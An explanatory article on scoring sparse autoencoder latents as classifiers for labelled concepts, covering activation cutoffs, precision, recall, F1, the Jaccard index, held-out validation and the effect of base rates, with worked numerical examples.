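# Matching sparse autoencoder latents to labelled concepts with activation cutoffs and F1 scores

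## How a latent becomes a classifier for a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model reads, each layer of the model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single one of those numbers rarely has a clear meaning. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, its dictionary. One entry of the list is a latent. On every input a latent has an activation, zero or positive, which is the weight of its direction in the sum. Many papers call latents "features". In the standard design the activation of latent i on an activation vector x is

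f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

where w_i is a learned vector, b_i a learned number, and ReLU an operation that turns negative values into zero. The latent therefore stays at zero unless x points far enough along w_i. A second layer, the decoder, multiplies each activation by the latent's direction and adds up the results to approximate x. Training minimises the error of that approximation plus a penalty on the activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty for a hard rule, such as keeping only the 32 largest activations on each input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model made by Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million latents, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

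Sparse autoencoders are trained on unlabelled data, with an objective that rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a latent represents. One way is to read the inputs that activate the latent most strongly and propose a name for it. The test described here starts instead with a concept the researcher has already chosen, and uses labelled examples to check whether any latent in the dictionary corresponds to it.

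One reason to check whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept is that someone may want to use that latent to monitor the model. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, sycophancy, bias and security flaws in code, but they acknowledge that their set of latents is incomplete and report that rarer concepts seem to need larger dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

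The other reason is to evaluate the SAE itself. Researchers have no complete list of the concepts a good dictionary should contain, so they rely on proxies such as reconstruction error, but even a partial list is useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that if one expects an SAE to discover a particular feature, one can judge the SAE by checking whether it has a latent for that feature. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) based their evaluation on this idea in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello, games whose rules supply a long list of candidate concepts, such as "there is a knight on f3".

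*Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts, defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that may or may not be present in an input. It defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Under these definitions, a latent is a candidate yes/no classifier for a concept and can be scored like any other classifier.

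### The procedure for one latent

The researcher first chooses the unit that carries the label. In the chess and Othello work, it is a position in the game record. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studies a protein language model, which reads a chain of amino acids much as other models read text, and uses labels for single amino acids. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses labels for whole images. Labels and activations must refer to the same unit. If a dataset labels whole passages but the SAE gives one activation per token, the researcher must combine each passage's activations into one value, for example by keeping the largest. A latent that is active on a single word then counts as active for the entire passage, so the same latent can score quite differently under token labels and passage labels.

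Next, the researcher runs the model over the labelled dataset, passes its activations through the SAE's encoder and records every latent's activation on every unit. A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a cutoff and off otherwise. The choice of cutoff matters a good deal. Klotz and colleagues set it at zero, while Karvonen and colleagues try a series of fractions of each latent's maximum activation. Any cutoff discards information about how strongly a latent is active. Klotz and colleagues do this on purpose, because they want a latent that encodes several concepts at different activation strengths to score badly. In their view, such a latent has failed to separate those concepts.

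Each unit now has two binary marks, one for the latent and one for the concept, and falls into one of four groups. In a true positive (TP) the latent is on and the concept is present. A false positive (FP) has the latent on without the concept, a false negative (FN) has the concept with the latent off, and a true negative (TN) has neither. The counts make up a confusion table. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 tokens, of which 100 carry the concept, and that a latent is on for 90 of those 100 and for 70 others:

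| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent on | 90 (TP) | 70 (FP) | 160 |
| Latent off | 10 (FN) | 9,830 (TN) | 9,840 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of units with the latent on that carry the concept:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 160 = 0.56

Recall is the share of units with the concept on which the latent is on:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 0.90

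F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, which reduces to a simple formula in the counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 180 / 260 = 0.69

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because a plain average can give a high score to a useless latent. For example, a latent that is on for all 10,000 tokens carries no information, but it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, so the plain average is about 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers and is about 0.02.

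The 9,830 true negatives are not in the formula for F1, but they dominate accuracy, the share of all units that the latent classifies correctly. The latent in the example has an accuracy of 99.2%, but a latent that was never on would reach 99.0%. When a concept is rare, as most interesting ones are, accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a latent tracks it.

### F-beta and the Jaccard index

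F1 treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. F-beta relaxes this with a parameter β that sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

At β = 1 this is F1. Smaller values favour precision and larger values favour recall. The latent in the example has better recall than precision, so its F0.5 falls to 0.61 while its F2 rises to 0.80. Besides looking for a single latent per concept, Klotz and colleagues assemble small groups of latents and count a group as on when any member is on. They recommend selecting the members by F0.5, because other members may detect the instances that one latent misses, but they can't remove the false positives it adds.

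The Jaccard index, which work on images usually calls intersection over union (IoU), is the number of units where latent and concept coincide divided by the number where at least one of them occurs:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

In the example J is 90 / 170, or 0.53. It contains the same information as F1. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP + FP + FN gives F1 = 2J / (1 + J), and solving for J gives

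J = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33, and an F1 of 0.8 to one of 0.67. Each score always rises with the other, so both rank the latents for a concept in the same order, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) prove in an appendix to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Readers comparing papers should first convert the scores to the same metric, because a Jaccard index of 0.5 is a better result than an F1 of 0.5.

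F1 and the Jaccard index rank individual matches the same way, but their averages over several concepts can rank dictionaries differently. For example, the best latents of dictionary A might have F1 scores of 1.0 and 0.4 on two concepts, while those of dictionary B score 0.72 on both. B then has the higher mean F1 (0.72 against 0.70), but A has the higher mean Jaccard index (0.63 against 0.56), because the Jaccard index gives more weight to a near-perfect match than F1 does.

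### When the concept predicts the neuron

So far, the label has been the truth and the latent the prediction. Some of the literature on explaining neurons (single units of a network, which researchers were labelling before SAEs came into use) does the reverse. Someone proposes a description such as "responds to dogs", and the evaluation measures how well it predicts when the neuron is on, so the neuron's behaviour is the truth and the concept is the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues call this the simulation framing and the other the classification framing. Their main text uses simulation, though they say the choice is arbitrary and that published papers use both, which leads to conflicting definitions of precision.

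Switching from one framing to the other swaps false positives and false negatives but leaves true positives and true negatives unchanged. Precision in one framing is therefore recall in the other. F1 and the Jaccard index stay the same because both use only the sum of false positives and false negatives, along with the true positives.

Oikarinen and colleagues have a small example that shows both the naming problem and why one of the two numbers alone is not enough. Six pictures show, in order, a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is on for the first three and off for the rest. Scored against four candidate concepts, with precision and recall in the classification sense, it comes out as follows:

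| Concept | Precision (their "recall") | Recall (their "precision") | F1 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Precision does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad but still gets a perfect score because every picture that activates the neuron contains an animal. Recall has the opposite problem and gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only the scores that combine precision and recall identify "pet" as the best match.

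A very common way of checking an interpretation measures little besides precision. Researchers show raters the inputs on which a neuron or latent is most active and ask whether the proposed concept is present. This measures precision in the classification sense, which Oikarinen and colleagues show is equal to "recall" as they define it. Templeton and colleagues did something close to this when they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well text that activated a latent fitted the latent's description. A good rating shows that the concept tends to be present when the latent is active, but not how often the concept is present when the latent is inactive. Measuring that requires labels on inputs that were not selected for activating the latent.

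Checking the denominator is a safe way to read a table of results. If it counts the inputs on which the latent is on, the number is precision as defined here, whatever the column is called. Swapping precision and recall also turns F_β into F_(1/β), so one paper's F0.5 can be another's F2.

### From one latent to a whole dictionary

The researcher repeats the calculation for every pairing of a latent with a concept. Simon and Zou had more than 10,000 latents in each layer and 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert annotations on proteins, so they had over four million pairs per layer. For each concept, the researcher then keeps the latent with the highest F1. One latent can be the best match for several concepts, which Klotz and colleagues take as a hint that the latent mixes them.

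Picking the best of thousands of latents inflates the score, because some latent will fit the labels well by luck. Simon and Zou guard against this by choosing the latent on one part of the data and measuring its F1 on a held-out part. Klotz and colleagues ran the matching on an untrained SAE with random weights. Its scores rose as its dictionary grew, purely because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental fit. They subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's before comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

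Finally, the researcher compares the latent's best F1 with the required F1, the score needed to declare a match. Simon and Zou require more than 0.5. The latent in the worked example has a best F1 of 0.69, so it would count as a match by their standard, but not if the required F1 were 0.7.

Studies then summarise the matches in different ways that are easy to confuse. Some report the share of concepts that have a matching latent. In Simon and Zou, up to 143 of the 433 Swiss-Prot concepts had one, or about a third. Others count the latents that match any concept, and the same study found up to 2,548 of those in a single layer. The second number is much larger because many latents can match one concept. If ten latents match the same binding site, they add ten to the count of latents but only one to the count of concepts. The latent count is therefore a fair measure of how much of the dictionary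 the annotations can describe, but a poor guide to how many of the annotated concepts the dictionary contains.

Another summary averages the best F1 for each concept over all concepts, which avoids setting an arbitrary required F1. Karvonen and colleagues call this average coverage, and it reaches 1 only if every concept has a latent that classifies it perfectly. The one-latent version of Klotz and colleagues' MATCHScore is also a mean of best F1s. Such an average doesn't show how much the scores vary between concepts. For example, if one dictionary has best F1s of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on four concepts and another has 0.6 on all four, both average 0.6. The first matches two concepts whether the required F1 is 0.5 or 0.7, while the second matches all four at 0.5 and none at 0.7. Which dictionary is better depends on whether one needs reliable latents for a few concepts or a rough signal for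 all of them.

Scores can also be averaged over latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial activations with 16,384 known true features, assigns each latent to the true feature it matches best and reports the mean precision, recall and F1 across all latents. A latent that matches no feature well lowers these averages, but a true feature that no latent has picked up doesn't affect them. Coverage, by contrast, falls when true features are missed and is unaffected by latents that match nothing. A small dictionary of clean latents can therefore have high average scores but low coverage.

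## How the cutoff and the required F1 are chosen

Every count of matches depends on two numbers that the researcher picks: the cutoff and the required F1. The worked example above kept quiet about the cutoff. Its latent was on for 160 of the 10,000 tokens because the cutoff stood at 0.1. Sorted by activation, the same tokens look like this:

| Activation | Concept present | Concept absent | Present per absent |
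|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 8 | 430 | 0.02 |
| Zero | 2 | 9,400 | 0.0002 |

Moving the cutoff from one boundary to the next gives three quite different classifiers:

| Cutoff | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
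| 0 | 98 | 500 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

If the required F1 is 0.5, the latent matches the concept at a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.1 but not at zero. All three rows use the same latent, labels and tokens, so the different results come only from the cutoff.

### Rules for the cutoff

The simplest rule counts a latent as on whenever its activation is above zero. Klotz and colleagues and *SynthSAEBench* both use this rule. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which compares four SAE designs on data with labelled concepts, uses a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, which is nearly the same. The rule has no setting, so nobody can tune it to make a result look better. It depends on training having put the boundary between off and on in the right place. But training rewards reconstruction, and a small activation can slightly improve reconstruction even when the concept is absent.

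Weak activations seem to be less reliable than strong ones. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a latent for "board" induction, in which a model predicts the word "board" because the same sequence occurred earlier in the text. At high activations the latent is very specific to this pattern, but at low ones it has many false positives. The paper lists three possible causes. The rule that produced the labels may have missed looser cases of the pattern. The dictionary may be too small, with about 16,000 latents for a model whose vocabulary alone has 50,000 tokens, so that concepts without their own latent appear as mixtures of others. Or the model may store concepts in directions that are not at right angles, so that one concept weakly activates the latent for another. A higher cutoff removes these weak activations, but it also discards correct detections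 if the labels missed real cases of the pattern.

The cutoff can change which concept fits a latent. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one latent's strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, while those between 1.58 and 2.02 seem to relate to international conflict in general. Another latent activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle and more weakly on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. A researcher who tests the label "nuclear weapons" with a cutoff at zero may reject a latent whose strongest activations match that label well.

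An activation above zero also means different things for different SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE learns an activation threshold for each latent, so its latents come with a cutoff built in. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of activations per input, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports evidence that their latents have fewer spurious positive activations than ReLU latents. Automatically generated explanations recovered over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly worse precision. Comparing SAEs at a cutoff of zero therefore puts ReLU latents at a disadvantage that a better cutoff might remove.

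Latents also differ in scale, and an activation of 2 can be strong for one and weak for another. A common remedy is to set the cutoff at a fraction of each latent's own maximum. Karvonen and colleagues count a latent as on when

f_i(x) > t · f_i^max

where f_i^max is an estimate of the latent's largest activation over the dataset and t lies between 0 and 1. Simon and Zou get the same effect by rescaling. They find each latent's maximum over 50,000 proteins and divide by it, so that every latent runs from 0 to 1.

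Because the cutoff is a fraction t of the maximum activation, a single token can change it. If the highest activation in the example is 1 and a token without the concept is then added with an activation of 5, the cutoff at t = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Only the new token lies above it, so F1 falls from 0.71 to zero. At t = 0.1, the cutoff rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and F1 hardly changes. The maximum also tends to grow with the amount of data, so t = 0.5 is stricter on a million tokens than on ten thousand. For the board games, the best t was typically 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so a fixed t of 0.5 would have been a poor choice.

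Some studies apply the same absolute activation cutoff to many latents. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) found better interpretation scores with a higher cutoff. The paper acknowledges that a shared cutoff may be unfair to the crosscoder, one of the designs it compares, because the crosscoder combines activations from several layers and so has a different scale. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets one cutoff per SAE, at the median of all positive activations pooled over latents and examples. It uses this cutoff to measure firing rates, not F1. Using it for matching would be awkward, because a latent that only activates weakly would never count as on.

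A percentile rule avoids the problem of scale, and outliers barely affect it, because it uses only the order of the activations. A researcher might count a latent as on for the 1% of tokens where its activation is highest. This fixes the firing rate in advance, so the rule works only if the concept is about as common as the chosen percentage. With 10,000 tokens, the latent is on for 100. If the concept occurs on 500 tokens, recall can't exceed 0.2 and F1 can't exceed about 0.33, however good the latent is. If the concept occurs on only 10 tokens, precision can't exceed 0.1 and F1 can't exceed about 0.18.

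In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) take the percentile from a different set, the activations on tokens that carry the concept. A cutoff at the top 10% passes only one in ten of these tokens, so if each token were scored separately, recall would be 0.1 and F1 could be at most 0.18. They instead score whole images or texts, and count the concept as present if any token passes. For most of the concepts they tested with probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that reads both text and images, F1 peaked when only the top 5 to 10% passed. One strong token is enough to detect the concept in a passage, and the high cutoff excludes weak false positives, which accumulate as passages get longer. In the worked example, 5% of tokens without the concept are active at a cutoff of zero. If these false positives fell at random, a passage of 100 tokens without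 the concept would have a 99% chance of containing at least one, compared with 10% at a cutoff of 0.5.

A cutoff that suits token labels may therefore be much too low for passage labels. It is less clear how far this applies to SAE latents. Goldberg and colleagues found that F1 for SAE latents was similar at every percentile they used, probably because SAE training already makes activations sparse.

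The remaining rule is to try several cutoffs and keep the one with the highest F1. Karvonen and colleagues try ten values of t, from 0 to 0.9. Simon and Zou try 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for every pairing of a latent with a concept. A sweep requires no guess about scale or frequency, but it can miss a better cutoff that isn't on the grid. If the stray token in the example had an activation of 50, the lowest cutoff above zero on a grid of tenths would be 5, and the best F1 in the sweep would be the 0.28 at a cutoff of zero. A sweep also uses the labels twice, to choose the cutoff and to measure F1.

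### Which cutoff gives the highest F1

There is an exact condition for the best cutoff. Suppose a latent has some number of true positives, false positives and false negatives at its current cutoff, and the researcher lowers the cutoff far enough to bring in one more band of tokens, with p positives and n negatives. The p positives stop being false negatives and become true positives. The n negatives become false positives. The Jaccard index goes from

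J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

to

J′ = (TP + p) / (TP + FP + FN + n)

The p positives don't change the denominator, because it already included them as false negatives. J′ is the sum of the numerators of J and p/n divided by the sum of their denominators, so it lies between the two fractions. J′ is therefore higher than J when p/n is higher than J, and lower when p/n is lower. F1 rises and falls with the Jaccard index, so the same condition holds for F1.

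Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result for any real-valued score, by comparing F1 with and without a narrow slice of scores. To maximise F1, a classifier should count a score s as positive exactly when

b · p(s | present) / ((1 − b) · p(s | absent)) ≥ J*

Here b is the base rate, the two densities give how often the score occurs with and without the concept, and J* is the Jaccard index of the best classifier. The left side is the ratio of positives to negatives at that score. When the two sides are equal, labelling that score positive or negative gives the same F1.

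In the worked example, the top band alone gives a Jaccard index of 60/110, or 0.545. The next band has a ratio of 0.50, slightly below 0.545, so adding it lowers the index to 90/170, or 0.529. The band below that has a ratio of 0.02, and adding it lowers the index to 98/600, or 0.163. The best available cutoff is therefore 0.5, but only narrowly. If the middle band had 55 negatives instead of 60, its ratio would also be 0.545, and cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.1 would tie.

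The minimum ratio of positives to negatives at which a latent should count as on depends on how good the latent is overall. It would be constant if a researcher assigned fixed weights to the two kinds of error. A latent whose best Jaccard index is 0.8 should count as on only where positives are at least 0.8 times as common as negatives. For a latent whose best index is 0.1, one positive per ten negatives is enough. A sweep therefore tends to give weak latents low cutoffs, and a latent that carries no information about the concept gets its highest expected F1 when it is always on.

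A single cutoff can satisfy the condition only if the ratio of positives to negatives rises with activation. If a latent is active at middling levels for the concept and at high levels for something else, the best classifier would accept middling activations and reject high ones. No single cutoff can do that, so even the best F1 from a sweep understates how well the latent's activations can identify the concept.

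If the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive, the result becomes simpler still. The ratio of positives to negatives at score s is then s / (1 − s), and the condition s / (1 − s) ≥ J* rearranges to

s ≥ J* / (1 + J*) = F1* / 2

where F1* is the highest F1 that any cutoff achieves. So the best cutoff for a calibrated probability is half the best F1, and it can never be above 0.5. In the example, half of 0.706 is 0.353. The share of positives is 0.86 in the top band and 0.33 in the middle one, so the middle band again just misses.

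SAE activations are not probabilities, so half the best F1 can't be used directly as an activation cutoff. To use the corollary, a researcher must first convert activations into probabilities, for instance by measuring the share of positives in each activation band on labelled data. Even then, the cutoff applies only to that dataset. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. But if all the other items in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best expected F1 is close to 2/3, the cutoff is 1/3, and the same item counts as negative.

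Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, point out that much of the theory of optimal cutoffs holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. They also find that a classifier trained without regard to the costs of its errors can have a lower F1, even after a cutoff is chosen for its scores, than one trained with suitable costs. SAEs are trained without the labels, so even with its best cutoff, a latent may have a far lower F1 than a probe on the same model activations.

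### What a required F1 permits

An F1 of at least r means that the errors, false positives and false negatives together, number at most 2(1 − r)/r times the true positives. For r = 0.5 that is two errors for every hit. The table shows what common levels allow, with the last two columns worked out for 100 tokens that carry the concept:

| Required F1 | Errors allowed per hit | Lowest possible precision | False positives allowed if none are missed | Misses allowed if there are no false positives |
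|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 200 | 66 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 133 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 85 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 22 | 18 |

If the required F1 is r, a latent with perfect recall can pass with a precision as low as r / (2 − r), and a latent with perfect precision can pass with a recall that low. At a required F1 of 0.5, a matched latent could be wrong two out of three times it is on, or it could always be right when it is on but miss two thirds of the cases. A study that reports only the number of matches doesn't distinguish between these latents.

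Puthiya Parambath and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of labels, all combinations of false positives (FP) and misses (FN) that give the same F1 lie on a straight line. With 100 positives and an F1 of 0.5, the line is FP + 3FN = 200, so each additional miss must be offset by three fewer false positives. Misses matter more because each one also removes a true positive, even though the F1 formula gives both errors the same weight. At an F1 of 0.9, an additional miss must be offset by only about 1.2 fewer false positives.

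The required scores in published work are mostly conventions. Simon and Zou require an F1 of 0.5 but don't justify that number in their methods section. Network Dissection, an older method for naming neurons in image networks, sets its threshold on IoU instead of F1. A required F1 also means little without the cutoff rule, because a latent has to match a concept better to reach 0.5 with a cutoff fixed at zero than with the best of ten cutoffs.

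To find a required score with a stated reason, we have to look beyond F1. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests latents by intruder detection. Each trial has five windows of data, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and the task is to pick out the odd one. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The paper requires an accuracy of at least 0.5 because, even for the latent with the fewest trials (24), guessing would do that well at most about once in a thousand times. Requiring only significance at the 5% level would have passed 61 of the 141 latents.

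Researchers could justify a required F1 in the same way, by shuffling the labels, repeating the whole search over latents and cutoffs, and requiring an F1 that the shuffled labels almost never produce. That would show that a match is unlikely to be luck, but whether an F1 of 0.5 is good enough to act on depends on how much harm false positives and false negatives would do.

### When precision should count for more

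In the worked example, cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.1 give almost the same F1, yet nobody with a practical use in mind would be indifferent between them. If every alarm sends a person to read a transcript, the cutoff of 0.5 produces 10 false alarms and the cutoff of 0.1 produces 70. If the latent is a cheap first filter before a more careful check, the 40 misses at the higher cutoff are worse. F0.5 and F2 separate the two cases clearly:

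| Cutoff | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Precision should also get more weight when latents are used together. A latent for a common arrangement of chess pieces can reliably indicate a knight on f3, but knights also appear on f3 in many other arrangements, so the latent has low recall and a low F1 for "knight on f3". Karvonen and colleagues therefore require a precision of at least 0.95, rather than a minimum F1, when they reconstruct a board from many latents.

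Klotz and colleagues select latents by F0.5 for a similar reason. Their procedure adds latents to a group one at a time, looking each time at the instances the group still misses, and stops when the next latent no longer improves the group's F1. When they selected by F1, the first latent already gave a good match, but later latents soon added little. Giving precision more weight produced lower scores at first and required larger groups, but usually led to a higher final score. They chose F0.5 as a compromise between final score and group size. With up to 20 latents allowed, half of the 312 bird attributes they tested needed no more than five. They score the finished group by F1 because the group as a whole has to cover the concept.

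A sensible precision requirement also includes a minimum recall or a minimum number of activations. Otherwise, raising the cutoff until a latent is on for only one token gives a precision of 1 if that token happens to carry the concept.

### Choosing on one part of the data and scoring on another

Trying several cutoffs for each latent multiplies the number of candidate classifiers. Simon and Zou use five cutoffs on each of 10,240 latents per layer, which makes 51,200 classifiers per layer for each concept. Classifiers based on the same latent overlap, so they are not independent attempts, but the highest F1 will still be partly due to luck.

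Chance inflates F1 scores most when a concept is rare in the labelled data. Suppose only 5 of 10,000 tokens carry the concept, and 10,000 unrelated latents are each active on 5 random tokens. About 25 of those latents will be active on one of the concept's tokens and score an F1 of 0.2. On new data, their F1 would be almost zero.

Choosing the latent with the highest measured F1 also inflates the score when the latents really are related to the concept. If 20 similar latents each have a true F1 of 0.45, and the dataset is small enough to put an independent random error of about 0.05 on each measured score, the highest score will be around 0.54 on average. With a required F1 of 0.5, the researcher would usually declare a match even though every latent's true F1 is below the requirement.

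Choosing the cutoff adds its own error, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. In their example, the scores are pure noise, so the best policy is to count everything as positive. But on a finite sample, a cutoff that admits only the highest-scoring item can get a higher F1 if that item happens to be positive. More data does not make this less likely until the sample reaches about (1 − b)/b² items, where b is the base rate. That is 9,900 items at a base rate of 1%, and nearly a million at 0.1%. High cutoffs on rare concepts therefore deserve distrust, because their F1 depends on a handful of tokens.

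The researcher splits the labelled data into a validation set and a held-out set. They choose the latent and the cutoff on the validation set, fix both, and measure F1 once on the held-out set. A choice that scored well on the validation set only by chance then has no advantage. The split should keep all the tokens of one document in the same set, because near-copies of a sentence in both sets would preserve some of that advantage.

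Simon and Zou put 25,000 proteins in each half. They use the split to score the best latent for each concept and to count matching latents. A pairing counts only if its F1 is above 0.5 on both the validation half and the held-out half. A borderline pairing, with a true F1 of exactly 0.5, has about an even chance of passing in each half, so it passes both only about a quarter of the time. Goldberg and colleagues also tune cutoffs on validation data and report F1 on test data.

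Karvonen and colleagues use held-out data less consistently. For coverage, they describe a search over latents and cutoffs but no held-out set, so their coverage scores are probably somewhat too high. For board reconstruction, they select latents on 1,000 games and score them on 1,000 others, but their printed formula still uses the t that scores best on the test boards. This probably raises the scores only slightly, because there are only ten values of t to choose from.

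A large dictionary keeps some of its advantage even on a held-out set. The latents of an untrained SAE are random combinations of the model's activations, which contain information about the concept, so some of these latents will correlate with the concept, and the correlation can hold on new data. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an untrained SAE's score. A careful comparison of dictionaries of different sizes needs both the held-out set and this subtraction.

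## How base rates and label errors change the score

A held-out set guards against lucky choices of latent and cutoff, but it has the same mix of inputs and the same labelling mistakes as the data it came from. Changing either one can lower a latent's F1 from near 1 to near 0, even if the latent stays the same.

### F1 as a function of the base rate

Let p be the base rate, the share of inputs that carry the concept (written b in the formula from Lipton and colleagues above). Let r be the latent's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of inputs without the concept on which the latent is on. In a dataset of N inputs there are then prN true positives, p(1 − r)N false negatives and (1 − p)fN false positives. Putting these counts into the formula for F1 gives

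F1 = 2pr / (pr + (1 − p)f + p)

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) has an equivalent formula in medical terms, where r is sensitivity, 1 − f is specificity and p is prevalence.

Recall depends only on inputs with the concept, and the false-positive rate only on inputs without it. Changing the mix of the two therefore leaves both rates alone but changes precision, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out. For a latent with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the effect is large:

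| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At a base rate of 0.001, a million tokens include 1,000 with the concept, and the latent is on for 900 of them. It is also on for 1% of the other 999,000, which makes 9,990 false positives.

A latent with a recall of 0.9 reaches an F1 of at least 0.5 only if its false-positive rate is at most 1.7p / (1 − p), where p is the concept's base rate. This limit is 0.017 at a base rate of 0.01 and 0.0017 at a base rate of 0.001, so it is about ten times lower for a concept that is ten times rarer.

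A latent with a low F1 on a rare concept can still be highly informative about that concept. In the last row of the table, an input with the latent on is 83 times as likely as a random input to contain the concept. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares two test sets that have the same score distribution within each class but base rates of 0.5 and 0.01. Average precision, which summarises precision over all cutoffs, differed between the two sets, but at the low base rate it was still far above the 0.011 expected from a random ranking.

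### Balanced and natural test sets

Labelling natural text until it yields enough examples of a rare concept is expensive, so many datasets contain equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept. The latent from the worked example shows what this does. Its recall and false-positive rate at each cutoff come from the 10,000 tokens used earlier, and the last column applies them to a balanced set:

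| Cutoff | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at base rate 0.01 | F1 at base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.051 | 0.28 | 0.97 |

The cutoffs rank in the opposite order on the balanced set. A cutoff of zero scores higher there because only half of the inputs can produce false positives, so false positives lower F1 less. On natural text, the latent would fail a required F1 of 0.5 at that cutoff. A researcher who tunes the cutoff on balanced data and then uses it to monitor natural text will get five false alarms for every correct detection.

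Some tests of explanations that use the simulation framing also use balanced sets. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had a language model read an explanation and judge 50 sequences that activated the latent and 50 that did not. They report F1 instead of accuracy because latents are off far more often than on, but their balanced test sets have already removed that imbalance. A judge that accepted 90% of the activating sequences and 10% of the others would have an F1 of 0.90 on the balanced set, but only 0.15 on natural sequences if the latent were active in 1% of them.

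Converting a score from one base rate to another takes one extra weight. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) fixes a reference base rate p₀ and adjusts precision to the value it would have there. For F1, this amounts to multiplying the false positives by

w = p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

and computing 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN). Suppose a balanced set has 1,000 inputs of each kind, and a latent gets 900 true positives, 100 false negatives and 10 false positives. Its F1 is 0.94. For a reference base rate of 0.01 the weight is 99, the 10 false positives count as 990, and F1 falls to 0.62, as in the first table.

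Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this calibrated F1 to match latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that ordinary F1 is unreliable for comparing matches between tags because tags differ widely in frequency. A lower reference base rate puts more weight on false positives, so the choice of rate can change which latent scores highest as well as the scale of the scores. They found their results particularly sensitive to this rate, and settled on 0.001 after several rounds of checking whether the matched latents made the model write about the tag.

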